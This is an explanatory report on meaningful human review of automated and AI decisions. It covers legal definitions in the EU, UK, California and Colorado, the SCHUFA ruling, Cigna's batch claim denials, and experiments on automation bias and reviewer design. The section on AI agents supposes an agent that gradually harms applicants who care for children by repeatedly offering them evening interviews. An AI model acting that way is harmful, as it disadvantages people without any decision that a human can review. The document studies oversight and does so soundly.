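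The theoretical analysis in *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) attributes the disparity to the cap, a group's small share of the data, and differences in how strongly its distinguishing features show up. A developer could address the small share by collecting more data from that group, but its members are the people whose privacy is hardest to protect.

Groups can also differ in how well private training protects them. *On the Fairness of Privacy Protection* (2025) proposes a method that narrows this difference but slightly reduces accuracy. The method does not correct any existing unfairness in the model's outputs. To compare either accuracy or protection across ethnic groups, the developer again needs to know the ethnicity of the people in the data.

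## What counts as meaningful human review

Even a system that passes every test for safety, bias and privacy will get some individual cases wrong, so the law also requires a person who can notice and change the result. Nearly every process involves a person somewhere, but not always one who can do this. The Dutch case workers who checked flagged applications, for example, had the files but did not know why the model had picked them. Lawmakers and regulators have therefore had to define how much a person must do for their review to count as meaningful.

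### Review, oversight and timing

Human review means that a person checks an individual output or decision and has the power to change it. Human oversight covers the system as a whole. A hospital manager who monitors how often an alarm system goes off and can turn the system off is providing oversight, even if she never looks at individual alerts. Loan officers who read every refusal a bank's system issues are doing review, but if nobody compares refusals over time, the bank may not notice that the system has started turning down twice as many people.

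Human review can prevent harm if it happens before a decision takes effect, but afterwards it can only repair harm, and only for people who request it. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), part of the UK regulator's draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), calls the earlier check "human involvement" and the later one "human intervention". If a system rejects a job applicant on Monday and a recruiter reads her file on Friday because she complained, the recruiter has intervened, but Monday's decision was still fully automated. Checking a random sample of decisions counts as neither, because most people get no check and nobody in the sample asked for one.

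### The legal definitions

| Law | What it requires of the person | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| EU GDPR, Article 22 | Not defined; the article covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" | Without real involvement, the organisation needs explicit consent, contractual necessity or legal authorisation |
| UK GDPR, Article 22A | "Meaningful human involvement" in taking the decision | Without it, the organisation must provide safeguards, with tighter limits on special category data |
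| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Ability to understand the system, notice faults, override outputs and stop it | A duty for all high-risk systems, whoever makes the final decision |
| California privacy regulations | Knowing how to interpret the output, analysing it with other relevant information, and authority to change the decision | With such a person, the technology falls outside the rules |
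| Colorado SB 26-189 | Authority, training, primary evidence, understanding of the output, and no defaulting to it | People who suffer an adverse outcome can ask for such a review |

The European data protection authorities issued guidelines to fill the gap in Article 22, which the EU is now considering amending. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report from London's local-government technology office and the law firm Shoosmiths, quotes their requirement that a person's involvement be meaningful and not "just a token gesture". Under the guidelines, the person also needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

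The UK has written the word "meaningful" into law. Article 22A also requires organisations to consider how far profiling produced the decision, because a reviewer can hardly question a profile she cannot explain. The *Data Protection Act 2018* applies the same test to the police. They may withhold the usual safeguards, for example to protect an investigation, if they reconsider the decision as soon as practicable with meaningful human involvement. Ministers can specify by regulation, with Parliament's approval, which kinds of involvement count, both in policing and elsewhere, so the UK definition could change without a new Act.

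Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' abilities and limits, spot anomalies, interpret output correctly and stay aware of automation bias. These people must also be able to disregard or reverse an output and to interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

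These articles concern what people are able to do. Article 14 does not require anyone to check each output, except that two people must separately confirm a match from certain remote biometric systems. A lender could train two overseers, install a stop button and let the system refuse thousands of loan applications that nobody reads. It might comply with Article 14, but its refusals would still be solely automated decisions under the GDPR.

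The Colorado General Assembly wrote the most detailed definition of review. The reviewer must consider available, relevant primary evidence. For a loan, that would mean payslips and bank statements, not just a summary of the score. The reviewer must also know the output's intended use, its material limitations, the kinds of data behind it and the main factors that produced it, although the developer need not reveal trade secrets. A deployer has to offer the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", which weakens the requirement. The state attorney general must adopt rules on this right by 1 January 2027.

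Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) explains that Colorado's older privacy law distinguishes three levels of human involvement in profiling for important decisions. People can opt out if the processing is "solely automated" or "human reviewed", which includes a quick look by a person. A company may refuse the opt-out only if the processing is "human involved", which requires a person to give the data or output meaningful consideration.

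In California, adequate human review exempts a system from the rules. According to the law firm ZwillGen, Colorado's new law has no such blanket exemption, though a company whose staff examine every output and its inputs might argue that the system does not "materially influence" the outcome. Where review can exempt a system, organisations have a reason to overstate how involved their staff are.

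### Five conditions

The definitions differ in wording, but five conditions run through them:

- **Authority.** The reviewer can change the result herself. A clerk who must persuade a reluctant manager each time has much less authority than her job description suggests.
- **Competence.** She knows the subject and the system's typical mistakes. An experienced nurse may still not know that an alarm is unreliable in a patient's first hour.
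- **Information.** She has the original evidence and the main reasons for the output. The Dutch case workers had the evidence but not the reasons.
- **Time.** None of these laws sets a number of minutes, but nobody can consider evidence without the time to read it.
- **Independence.** She forms her own view, and her employer does not punish her for disagreeing with the system, for example through a target for cases closed per hour.

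An outsider cannot tell whether human review is meaningful just by looking at how often reviewers agree with the system. If a system is right in 98% of cases, a careful reviewer will agree with it about 98 times in 100, and a careless one 100 times. The ICO advises organisations to record how a person took part in each decision. A record of which documents the reviewer opened and what she concluded from them is far better evidence than a signature.

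### SCHUFA: when the score is the decision

A reviewer can lose her independence before the file reaches her if her organisation nearly always follows someone else's score. The EU's Court of Justice dealt with this in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender had refused a loan to a person known as OQ after receiving a poor score from the German credit agency SCHUFA. When OQ asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, the agency outlined its method but kept the weight of each factor secret.

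SCHUFA argued that the lenders made the decisions and it did not. The National Law Review reports that the court disagreed, ruling that calculating a score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract with the person. The facts before the court suggested that banks did rely on the score this way. An insufficient score led them to refuse a loan "in almost all cases", according to a passage quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*.

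Matheson's *CJEU delivers important decision on automated decision making under the GDPR* explains that the court wanted to close a gap. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would not have to explain its scoring, and the lender generally lacked the information to explain it. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* notes that the court also held that Article 22 prohibits such decisions in principle, so a borrower does not have to object before the protection applies. The CJEU sent the case back to a court in Wiesbaden to decide whether German law provided a valid exception.

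The ruling makes a loan officer's presence much less useful as a defence, but it leaves two problems. First, the court set no threshold for "draws strongly". A bank that refuses 98 of every 100 low scorers probably meets the test, while one that refuses 60 after looking at their income may not. Second, the test depends on how each bank uses the score, so the same score can be an automated decision at one bank and not at another, and the credit agency may not know which banks meet the test. The same reasoning could apply to a company whose CV scores lead employers to reject nearly every low scorer, although the court ruled only on credit agencies. The ruling does not bind British courts, because it came after the UK had left the EU.

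### What British employers were doing

In its draft guidance *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*, published on 31 March 2026, the ICO asks that reviewers have authority, competence and information for every decision about every person. The reviewer must check the decision before it takes effect, but the draft does not specify how much time they should have. Entering the data does not count as involvement, and neither does designing the system, because that happens long before anyone decides about a particular person.

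In one of the regulator's examples of meaningful review, a clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and a personnel manager reviews the records before deciding to issue a warning. If a system only applies a fixed rule set by a person, such as a shop's list of accepted payment cards, the regulator does not regard the result as the system's own decision.

Consultation closed on 29 May. A new Information Commission took over the ICO's functions on 30 September. On 13 November, its report *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described the guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming, and no final version appears to have come out by early December. The guidance will also inform a statutory code of practice.

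Alongside the draft, the ICO published *Recruitment rewired*, a report on more than 30 employers that had talked to it voluntarily between March 2025 and January 2026. According to the report, many of them were probably making solely automated decisions. But most told the ICO that their tools only supported decisions, because hiring managers looked at the scores on a screen and selected the candidates themselves.

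The ICO's chapter *Meaningful human involvement* describes a tool that rates job candidates red, amber or green. The manager has been trained to review everyone, but she concentrates on the greens, looks at some of the ambers and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO considers the red candidates' rejections solely automated, even though she clicked the button. Candidates for the same job can therefore fall under different rules, and the red candidates, who most need a person's attention, are the least likely to get it.

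The employers worked this way because companies buy the tools to save time. The ICO's *Key findings* gives the example of a company with about 10,000 applications for 100 apprentice and graduate jobs. Reading each application for five minutes would take more than 800 hours. The ICO lets employers either review every candidate properly or accept that the decision is automated and provide the legal safeguards.

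The findings come from volunteers rather than an audit, so they cannot show how common the practice is, but they cast doubt on more reassuring figures. In a government survey cited in the ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), 84% of organisations using AI said they checked its outputs, and 2% reported no oversight. The same document reports that 1% of UK businesses used automated decision-making in 2024 and suggests the figure is low because many systems keep some human involvement. If other organisations mislabel their tools as these employers did, the true share is higher.

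### Batches of claims and stacks of applications

The best-known example of nominal human review comes from the American health insurer Cigna. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on a Cigna system called PxDx, which compared the diagnosis on each claim with a list of the tests and procedures the company would pay for. The system flagged mismatches, and doctors could sign the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

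At 1.2 seconds per claim, Cigna's doctors spent 100 hours on claims that would have taken 25,000 hours at five minutes each. The doctors had authority and medical training, but nobody can examine evidence or form an independent view in 1.2 seconds. Cigna replied that PxDx was a simple sorting tool without AI, that it covered mostly low-cost tests, and that patients had already received the care.

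A list of which tests go with which diagnoses looks like a fixed rule set by people. On the UK regulator's approach, applying it might not count as an automated decision, in which case the question of meaningful involvement would not arise. The counterargument is that medical necessity depends on the patient. A test that is pointless for most people with a diagnosis may be essential for someone with an unusual history, which the list cannot take into account.

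Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023. In the last widely reported ruling, in March 2025, the judge let part of the case go ahead. The patients' health plans had promised that a medical director would decide whether care was necessary, and the judge found it plausible that Cigna's process broke that promise, but he did not rule on whether it had. Since January 2025, California has also required a licensed professional to make such decisions and barred insurers from letting an AI tool deny care as medically unnecessary. Colorado's detailed definition would do little for these patients because most health insurers are exempt from it.

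*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* describes the usual sequence: software extracts the facts from each CV, encodes them, scores the applicants and produces a shortlist, and a person makes the "final" decision only after that. If a recruiter sees only the top 20 of 2,000 applicants, the ranking alone determines the outcome for the other 1,980, however well the recruiter reviews the 20.

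At three minutes per application, reading all 2,000 would take 100 hours, compared with one hour for the top 20. A British employer can still read only the top 20 if it tells rejected applicants about the automated decision and lets them contest it with a person. It can also use fixed entry requirements, such as a driving licence for a driver, which the regulator does not treat as automated decisions. In the EU, the employer needs one of the exceptions in Article 22. Under the authorities' guidelines, automated shortlisting may be necessary before a contract when there are tens of thousands of applications, but it is less clear that it would be necessary for 2,000.

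### AI reviewers and AI agents

A second AI could read all 2,000 applications in minutes without tiring. Its review would not count legally as human involvement, because the UK test requires a human and Colorado's requires an individual whom the deployer designates. Whether it improves the decisions depends on whether the two systems make different mistakes. Suppose the first system gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong. A reviewing system that tends to make different mistakes might catch 80 of them. One built on the same model might make many of the same mistakes and catch only 30, and its approval would make the other 70 wrong decisions look more reliable.

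The second system is most useful for choosing cases for a person to read. If the two systems disagree about 150 of 2,000 applicants, a recruiter can review those 150. But the other 1,850 decisions remain automated, and the employer owes those applicants the same safeguards as before.

If an AI agent takes 300 steps an hour, a person approving each one must make a decision every 12 seconds. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence. If she approves every step, she might as well do the work herself. If she only looks at overall patterns, she may notice harm too late. They propose that she set the agent's rules, values and limits in advance, specify when it must stop and ask, and afterwards read its logs and revise the rules. They argue that this counts as human oversight under Article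 14 of the EU AI Act.

Instructions written before an AI agent starts work do not necessarily count as human review. The UK regulator says that work at the design stage is not involvement in a particular decision, and the same reasoning seems to apply to these instructions. If the instruction is a fixed rule, such as "decline anyone without a work permit", a person has arguably made the decision already. If it is "decline weak candidates", the agent makes the judgment, and its rejections are solely automated unless a person considers each one first.

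The rules on automated decisions apply to significant decisions, not to every step that leads to them. An agent that runs a hiring process can look up calendars and send reminders without review, as long as it stops for review before rejecting anyone. But reviewing only significant decisions does not catch harm that builds up gradually. An agent might repeatedly offer evening interviews to applicants who have said that they care for children. None of these emails is a significant decision, but some of these applicants will give up, and there will be no rejection for anyone to review.

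The ICO's call for evidence on agents ran from October to 20 November 2026. Heaton (2026), in *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?*, quotes the ICO's director of technology regulation, who said an agent's autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance". This settles who is responsible, but leaves open how anyone should review work done at the speed of an agent.

### Why require a person at all

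The most practical argument for human review is that people correct errors. A person can ring a parent about a missing signature or recognise that a gap on a CV was cancer treatment. But reviewers also overturn correct results. Suppose a system gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong, and reviewers correct 40 of them. If they also wrongly change 3% of the 900 correct results, they add 27 errors, and the total falls from 100 to 87. If they wrongly change 5%, they add 45, and the total rises to 105. Experiments are needed to find out whether reviewers reduce or increase the total.

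The argument from dignity is that someone who may lose her home is owed a hearing by a person who can understand what that means, regardless of how accurate a machine would be. Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson, in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), add that people who judge others should themselves be open to judgment, which a machine is not. This is persuasive for a prison sentence or a child's removal from her family, and less so for a credit-card limit. It also gives little support to hurried review, because a claimant gains no dignity from a doctor who never opens her file. Not everyone wants a human judge, either. The people the ICO surveyed worried about automated hiring, but they accepted that it can reduce bias and were generally comfortable with it for filtering CVs.

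A third reason is responsibility, since a person can explain a decision, apologise and face consequences. Baum and colleagues argue that whoever sets an agent's limits must answer for what it does, even if they were not at fault, because they could have taken precautions. This is fairer than blaming the last employee to click "approve", who may have had seconds to decide and no say in buying the system. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) how such people take the blame for failures they could barely control.

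In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies ask of them. He argues that the requirement then does harm because it gives agencies a reason to adopt systems they could not otherwise defend. For example, an agency that would never let a model with a 40% false positive rate stop people's benefits on its own may accept the model if an official has to confirm each case, even if the official confirms nearly all of them.

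The objection is strongest where human involvement exempts a system from the rules, as it does under Article 22, its UK replacement and the California regulations. It is weaker against the AI Act, which holds a high-risk system to the same accuracy, data and documentation requirements whether or not a person makes the final decision. It also does not show that removing the reviewer would help, since a bad system would then cause harm unchecked. Green proposes reversing the burden of proof, so that before using a system with human reviewers, an agency would have to justify using the system at all and show evidence that the reviewers can do the job.

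## How well human review works: the evidence

Laws that require human review assume that a person who checks an AI system's outputs will catch its errors and its discrimination. To do this, the reviewer has to notice that an output may be wrong, know the right answer and be willing to override the system, while leaving correct outputs alone. Some errors can get through at each step. For example, if reviewers notice 80% of a system's errors, know the right answer in 70% of those cases and act on it in 80% of the cases where they know it, they correct only about 45% of the errors.

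Reviewers can rely on a machine too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other available evidence shows it to be wrong. It includes missing a problem because the system raised no alarm. Over-rejection, which psychologists call algorithm aversion, is the tendency to dismiss a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgment.

Discrimination is especially hard to catch this way, because a single file rarely reveals it.

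### The Joint Research Centre experiment

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house research service, tested whether professionals correct a discriminatory system (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, 2024). The researchers first had 528 people in Italy and Germany add up numbers for five minutes and decide how much of a loan to pay back. They used the results to train models to predict who would perform or repay well. The "generic" models used age, education, income, an interview score, sex and nationality, while the "fair" models left out sex and nationality. The generic models strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

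The researchers then recruited 1,411 people who work in human resources or banking in the two countries. They randomly assigned 460 to decide alone, 474 to receive advice from a fair model and 477 to receive it from a generic one. Each participant saw 12 pairs of applicants, chose whom to hire or lend to, and earned money according to how one of the chosen applicants had actually done. The researchers told those who received advice whether relying on the model could lead them to discriminate, and showed them how it graded each characteristic.

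In a longer report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) compare participants' choices with the models' recommendations. Participants followed the fair and the generic advice equally, but did not follow either very much. Even when the model favoured one applicant as strongly as it could, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

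| | No AI | Fair AI | Generic AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repaid per 100 points lent: participants' choices | 109 | 107 | 110 |
| Repaid per 100 points lent: AI's choices | – | 115 | 120 |
| Sums solved by the person hired: participants' choices | 59 | 60 | 60 |
| Sums solved by the person hired: AI's choices | – | 61 | 65 |

The average applicant repaid 108 points and solved 61 sums, so the professionals did no better than random selection, with or without advice. These results may overstate how well the models performed, because the researchers did not test them on a separate group of people.

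Even this weak influence changed who was chosen. Participants who decided alone slightly favoured women. The published regression implies that they chose a woman over an otherwise similar man about 54% of the time. With the fair AI this gap disappeared, and with the generic AI it became a bias against women, most clearly among male participants. German participants who decided alone chose an Italian over a similar German about 44% of the time, and the fair AI, which ignored nationality, did not change that. The generic AI made both German and Italian participants less likely to choose an Italian.

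Participants rated the two kinds of AI as equally fair and equally accurate, although the researchers had told them which kind they were using. How much they said they had relied on the AI was not significantly related to how often they followed it. The 13 participants interviewed afterwards tended to put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

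Gaudeul and colleagues interpret the low rate of agreement as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. The main problem was that participants could not tell good advice from bad. They also had little reason to correct the discrimination, since following the generic AI would have earned them more than following the fair one. An employer has the same incentive to follow a biased tool if it seems to pick productive workers.

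### When recruiters copy the AI's preference

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, found that people agreed much more closely with a biased system. They had 528 people in the United States screen CVs for 16 occupations, such as nurse practitioner and housekeeper. In each scenario, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three candidates for interview. Four candidates were qualified, two of them white and two black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth was clearly unqualified, and the researchers discarded scenarios in which a participant chose him. They also removed some faulty recommendations, which left 1,526 scenarios.

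The AI was simulated, so the researchers could set its racial preference. They took the moderate level from tests of real language models and made the severe level as extreme as possible. Each participant had to pick three of the four qualified candidates, so one group always got two places and the other got one. The table shows how often white candidates got two places in well-paid occupations.

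| AI's recommendations | AI favoured white candidates | Participants favoured white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate preference for white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe preference for white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate preference for other candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe preference for other candidates | 0% | 9% |

Without the AI, participants treated the groups about equally, so the bias in the other rows came from the AI. White candidates' share of interview places rose from about 50% to 63%. The 90% figure is not their share of interviews, because the other group always got at least one of the three places. The effect is still large, since about 95% of qualified white candidates got an interview, compared with 55% of qualified candidates in the other group. The ratio of 0.58 is far below the four-fifths mark.

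When the AI was severely biased against white candidates, even participants who rated its recommendations as low quality were about 45 percentage points less likely to choose a majority of white candidates for well-paid jobs.

Some participants took an implicit association test before they screened CVs. The test measures how quickly people pair racial groups with words about status, and companies use similar tests in bias training. Those who took it first were about 13 percentage points more likely to favour black or Hispanic candidates for well-paid jobs. HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes this as a 13% drop in bias, but the evidence is weaker than that suggests. Overall, task order affected choices differently for well-paid and badly paid jobs, but no individual comparison was statistically significant. The test also did not clearly change how closely people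 followed the AI.

The two experiments probably produced such different results because participants in the European one had more to base their choices on. Its applicants differed in education, income and interview score, and participants had just stated their own preferences on each. Wilson and colleagues made the four qualified CVs about equally good, so copying the AI was an easy way to choose between them. Real shortlists contain many near-ties, where a small bias in a ranking can decide who gets through.

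Neither experiment can show how often this happens at work. Most of the American participants were not professional recruiters, and nobody in either study had to work with the person they hired or answer to a rejected applicant. Participants also used the system for less than an hour, whereas a recruiter may learn over months where a tool fails, or may stop checking for failures. Aylin Caliskan, the senior author of the American study, told HRD that real hiring data are "almost impossible" to get because they are sensitive.

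### Doctors with right and wrong advice

The evidence from medicine is better, because a later operation or test often shows the right diagnosis. Wang, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence suppression as a strategy to mitigate artificial intelligence automation bias*, asked 40 clinicians from 20 Chinese hospitals to check 200 knee scans for a torn ligament. Each clinician read all the scans twice, at least 14 days apart, once with AI advice and once without, which produced 8,000 pairs of diagnoses.

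| Clinician's diagnosis | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right alone, right with AI | 79.9% | 5.3% |
| Right alone, wrong with AI | 0.3% | 1.7% |
| Wrong alone, right with AI | 10.4% | 0.8% |
| Wrong alone, wrong with AI | 0.3% | 1.3% |

Clinicians working with the AI were right 96.4% of the time, compared with 87.2% for the clinicians alone and 90.9% for the AI alone. When the AI was right, clinicians who had been wrong alone nearly always ended up with the right answer. But when the AI was wrong, clinicians who had been right alone switched to the wrong answer about a quarter of the time. These switches made up 45.5% of the errors that remained with AI help. In interviews afterwards, clinicians denied that the AI had misled them.

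Sports medicine specialists improved only from 96.5% to 98.2%, while orthopaedic surgeons without that training improved from 79.0% to 95.5%. An employer or benefits office that assigns review to its least experienced staff may still get better decisions than before, but those staff are the least likely to spot the system's mistakes.

Other studies found much greater harm from wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust. When later suggestions were wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The researchers made 12 of the 40 later suggestions wrong, a far higher error rate than a system in clinical use would have, so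 the study shows that wrong advice can mislead experts but not how often it does in practice.

Training does not reliably prevent AI errors from misleading reviewers. In a randomised trial that Sánchez also describes, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six written cases. Half could consult a language model's unaltered suggestions, and the others got suggestions with serious errors planted in three cases. The group given the errors reasoned less accurately. Because every participant had taken the course, the trial cannot show whether untrained doctors would have done worse.

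A missing alert can also mislead reviewers. When ten British breast-screening readers examined scans with cancers that an AI had failed to mark, they found a median of 71% of those cancers working alone, but only 39% when using the AI. The test set contained an unusually large number of AI errors, and ten readers is a small sample. Still, the result matters for any process in which staff check only what the system flags.

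Some evidence also comes from real care, although it involves much older software. *Black Box Warning* (2023) cites a study of electrocardiogram machines that had wrongly reported an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and patients received unnecessary drugs in 10% of cases.

According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026), people defer to an AI more as its output becomes harder to verify. A radiologist can look again at the spot the software marked, but a benefits official checking a fraud score may have to telephone an employer and wait for an answer. Human review may therefore be weakest in the kind of administrative decision for which lawmakers most often require it.

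### Breast screening in Sweden

The strongest evidence that people and AI can work well together comes from MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden's national breast-screening programme. Normally, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram for cancer risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read most mammograms, and two read those with the highest scores.

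In the trial of about 106,000 women that Sánchez summarises, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without it, and AI support cut their reading workload by 44%. The researchers also counted cancers that came to light between screening rounds, because a higher detection rate would mean little if screening with AI missed more dangerous cancers. There were 1.55 of these per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it, which met the trial's standard for showing that AI support was no worse. Screening correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups.

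MASAI tested the radiologists and the software together and did not separately measure how well the radiologists caught the software's errors. The radiologists may have missed some cancers because the software had not marked them, but any such misses did not outweigh the gains. The trial covered one programme and one product, and it did not measure deaths from breast cancer or the treatment of cancers that would never have caused harm.

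Using such a system may also weaken the skills of a hospital's staff. Sánchez reports on four Polish centres that began using AI to find precancerous growths during colonoscopy. Nineteen experienced doctors found at least one growth in 28.4% of colonoscopies in the three months before AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of those they did without AI in the three months after. They may have come to rely on the AI's prompts. But the study did not assign patients at random, and the patients may have differed between the two periods, so the result is only an early warning. If the effect is real, hospitals can rely less on doctors' judgment when the system fails.

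### When two are better than one

In a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues found that people with AI help did better on average than people alone, but worse than the more accurate of the two, person or AI, working alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were more accurate than the AI, but tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. The experiments dated from 2020 to 2023, so they mostly involved AI far weaker than today's.

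The pattern fits the requirement that a reviewer know better than the system. In a trial that Sánchez describes, 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases, and half of the physicians had access to GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the physicians who had access made little use of its better advice. Later results are somewhat more encouraging. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) mentions a randomised trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved physicians' performance, and other work suggesting larger gains when doctors receive training or the AI is part of a collaborative procedure.

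As systems improve, a reviewer who has only the same data as the system will have less and less to add. The best reason to include her is that she can still contribute information the system lacks, such as a conversation with the applicant or a document that nobody scanned. She can't do this if the review process gives her only the score and the same database record.

### Green's argument and the replies

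Ben Green concludes from experiments of this kind that oversight policies rely on an ability people mostly lack. He reads them as showing that people cannot reliably judge an algorithm's quality or correct its errors, and that explanations do little to help. He wants agencies to submit evidence for public review that supports both the algorithm and their oversight plan.

People's ability to oversee algorithms arguably varies with the task. In the knee study and MASAI, people and AI did better together, so it is too broad to say that people cannot oversee algorithms. But in both cases researchers measured the combined result before anyone relied on it, as Green asks agencies to do. Few employers or benefits offices have comparable evidence about their own reviewers.

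Human oversight is meant to do more than improve accuracy. *Better together* identifies three ways it is supposed to make AI fairer: by reducing bias and error, making a person accountable, and bringing empathy and attention to circumstances. Only the first depends directly on how many errors reviewers catch. But it is hardly fair to hold reviewers accountable for errors they had no realistic chance of noticing, and they can't attend to someone's circumstances without time to learn them.

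In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) divide oversight into layers. One person may correct single outputs as they appear, while others study the system's results over weeks and retrain or redesign it, and a compliance officer enforces legal and contractual duties. Because some of these people look at results across many cases, this is probably the best answer to Green where discrimination is the concern. But reviewing overall results does little for the applicant whose file is wrong today, so it cannot replace checking individual decisions.

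### Changing what reviewers see

Reviewers can record their own judgment before they see the system's. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this and two similar ways of making people think first, with 199 participants. These designs reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did, although participants disliked the most effective ones most. In 2022, Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with AI help. Those who gave a provisional answer first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. Judging first may therefore lead reviewers to accept less wrong advice but reject more correct advice. It also takes as long as deciding without the AI, so it suits serious decisions, such as stopping someone's benefits, better than routine ones.

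There is poor evidence that explaining an AI's predictions helps people review them. Miliard's *JAMA research* describes a randomised study from 2023 in which hospital clinicians in more than a dozen US states diagnosed patients from written cases, some of them with help from a deliberately biased AI. Images showing the basis for the AI's predictions did not significantly offset the harm from its bias, according to MDedge's *Systemic Bias in AI Models May Undermine Diagnostic Accuracy*.

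Showing the system's uncertainty is also not enough. The clinicians in the knee study saw a confidence figure beside each diagnosis, and the researchers had warned them not to rely on the AI when confidence was low. Some still made errors by following it. Wang and colleagues propose hiding the AI's diagnosis in the confidence range where it misleads more often than it helps. They estimate that this would have cut automation bias by 41.7%, but they used the same readings to find that range and to calculate the reduction, so the estimate may be too optimistic.

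In *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions can improve human-artificial intelligence collaboration*, Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026) simulated a similar approach with hospital data. A second model predicted when the first was likely to be unreliable, and those predictions were withheld. When the AI was better than the clinicians, this improved their combined result without making it less fair, and information about uncertainty helped further. When the clinicians were better, relying on them alone was often at least as fair. No real clinicians took part, and withholding uncertain predictions cannot prevent errors that a system makes with high confidence.

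### Testing the reviewers

People miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images for an object missed 7% of the objects when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. An AI system's remaining errors may therefore become harder to spot as the system improves. Airports counter this problem by inserting pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags, which keeps screeners alert and measures how many they catch.

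An organisation could test its reviewers in the same way, with invented cases that contain a wrong output. No published trial appears to have tested this on people who review AI decisions, so the case for it rests on the comparison with airports. The measurement alone would still be useful. If reviewers catch 30 of 50 planted errors, the organisation can estimate that they catch about 60% of errors of that kind, give or take 14 percentage points. The planted errors should resemble the system's real ones, because reviewers soon learn to recognise absurd cases. To test for discrimination, the organisation can give different reviewers the same file under different names.

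Many organisations already record how often reviewers override the system. A rate near zero is a reason to investigate, but two offices with the same rate can have opposite results. Suppose each uses the same system to approve or refuse 1,000 applications. The system is wrong in 100 cases at each office, and reviewers at both override it 50 times. If reviewers at one office override only wrong decisions, errors there fall to 50, while if reviewers at the other override only correct decisions, errors rise to 150.

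| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 100 | 100 |
| Override rate | 5% | 5% |
| Overrides that corrected an error | 40 | 10 |
| Overrides that created an error | 10 | 40 |
| Errors that reviewers accepted | 60 | 90 |
| Wrong final decisions | 70 | 130 |

Review removes almost a third of the errors at office A and adds almost a third at office B. To find out which office it resembles, an organisation needs experienced staff to decide some cases again without seeing the recommendation or the first reviewer's decision. They should recheck all 50 overrides and a random fifth (190) of the 950 accepted cases. At office A, they would find about 12 errors among the 190, which suggests 60 among all the accepted cases. With a sample this small, the true number could be from about 35 to 100, so it makes sense to combine results from several months.

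The organisation should also compare overrides between groups. If the system refuses 200 men and 200 women, and reviewers reverse the refusal for 20 men but only 8 women, the reviewers may be adding a bias that an audit of the model alone would not detect. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. Such data would have been useful to the participants in the Joint Research Centre experiment, because they could learn so little from their own impressions.

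### Fewer cases and more time

Checking every AI output can exhaust reviewers without finding much. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave small groups of psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 exam answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the kinds of mistake the AI tended to make, or to concentrate on borderline marks. The study recorded their experiences but did not measure how many errors each approach found.

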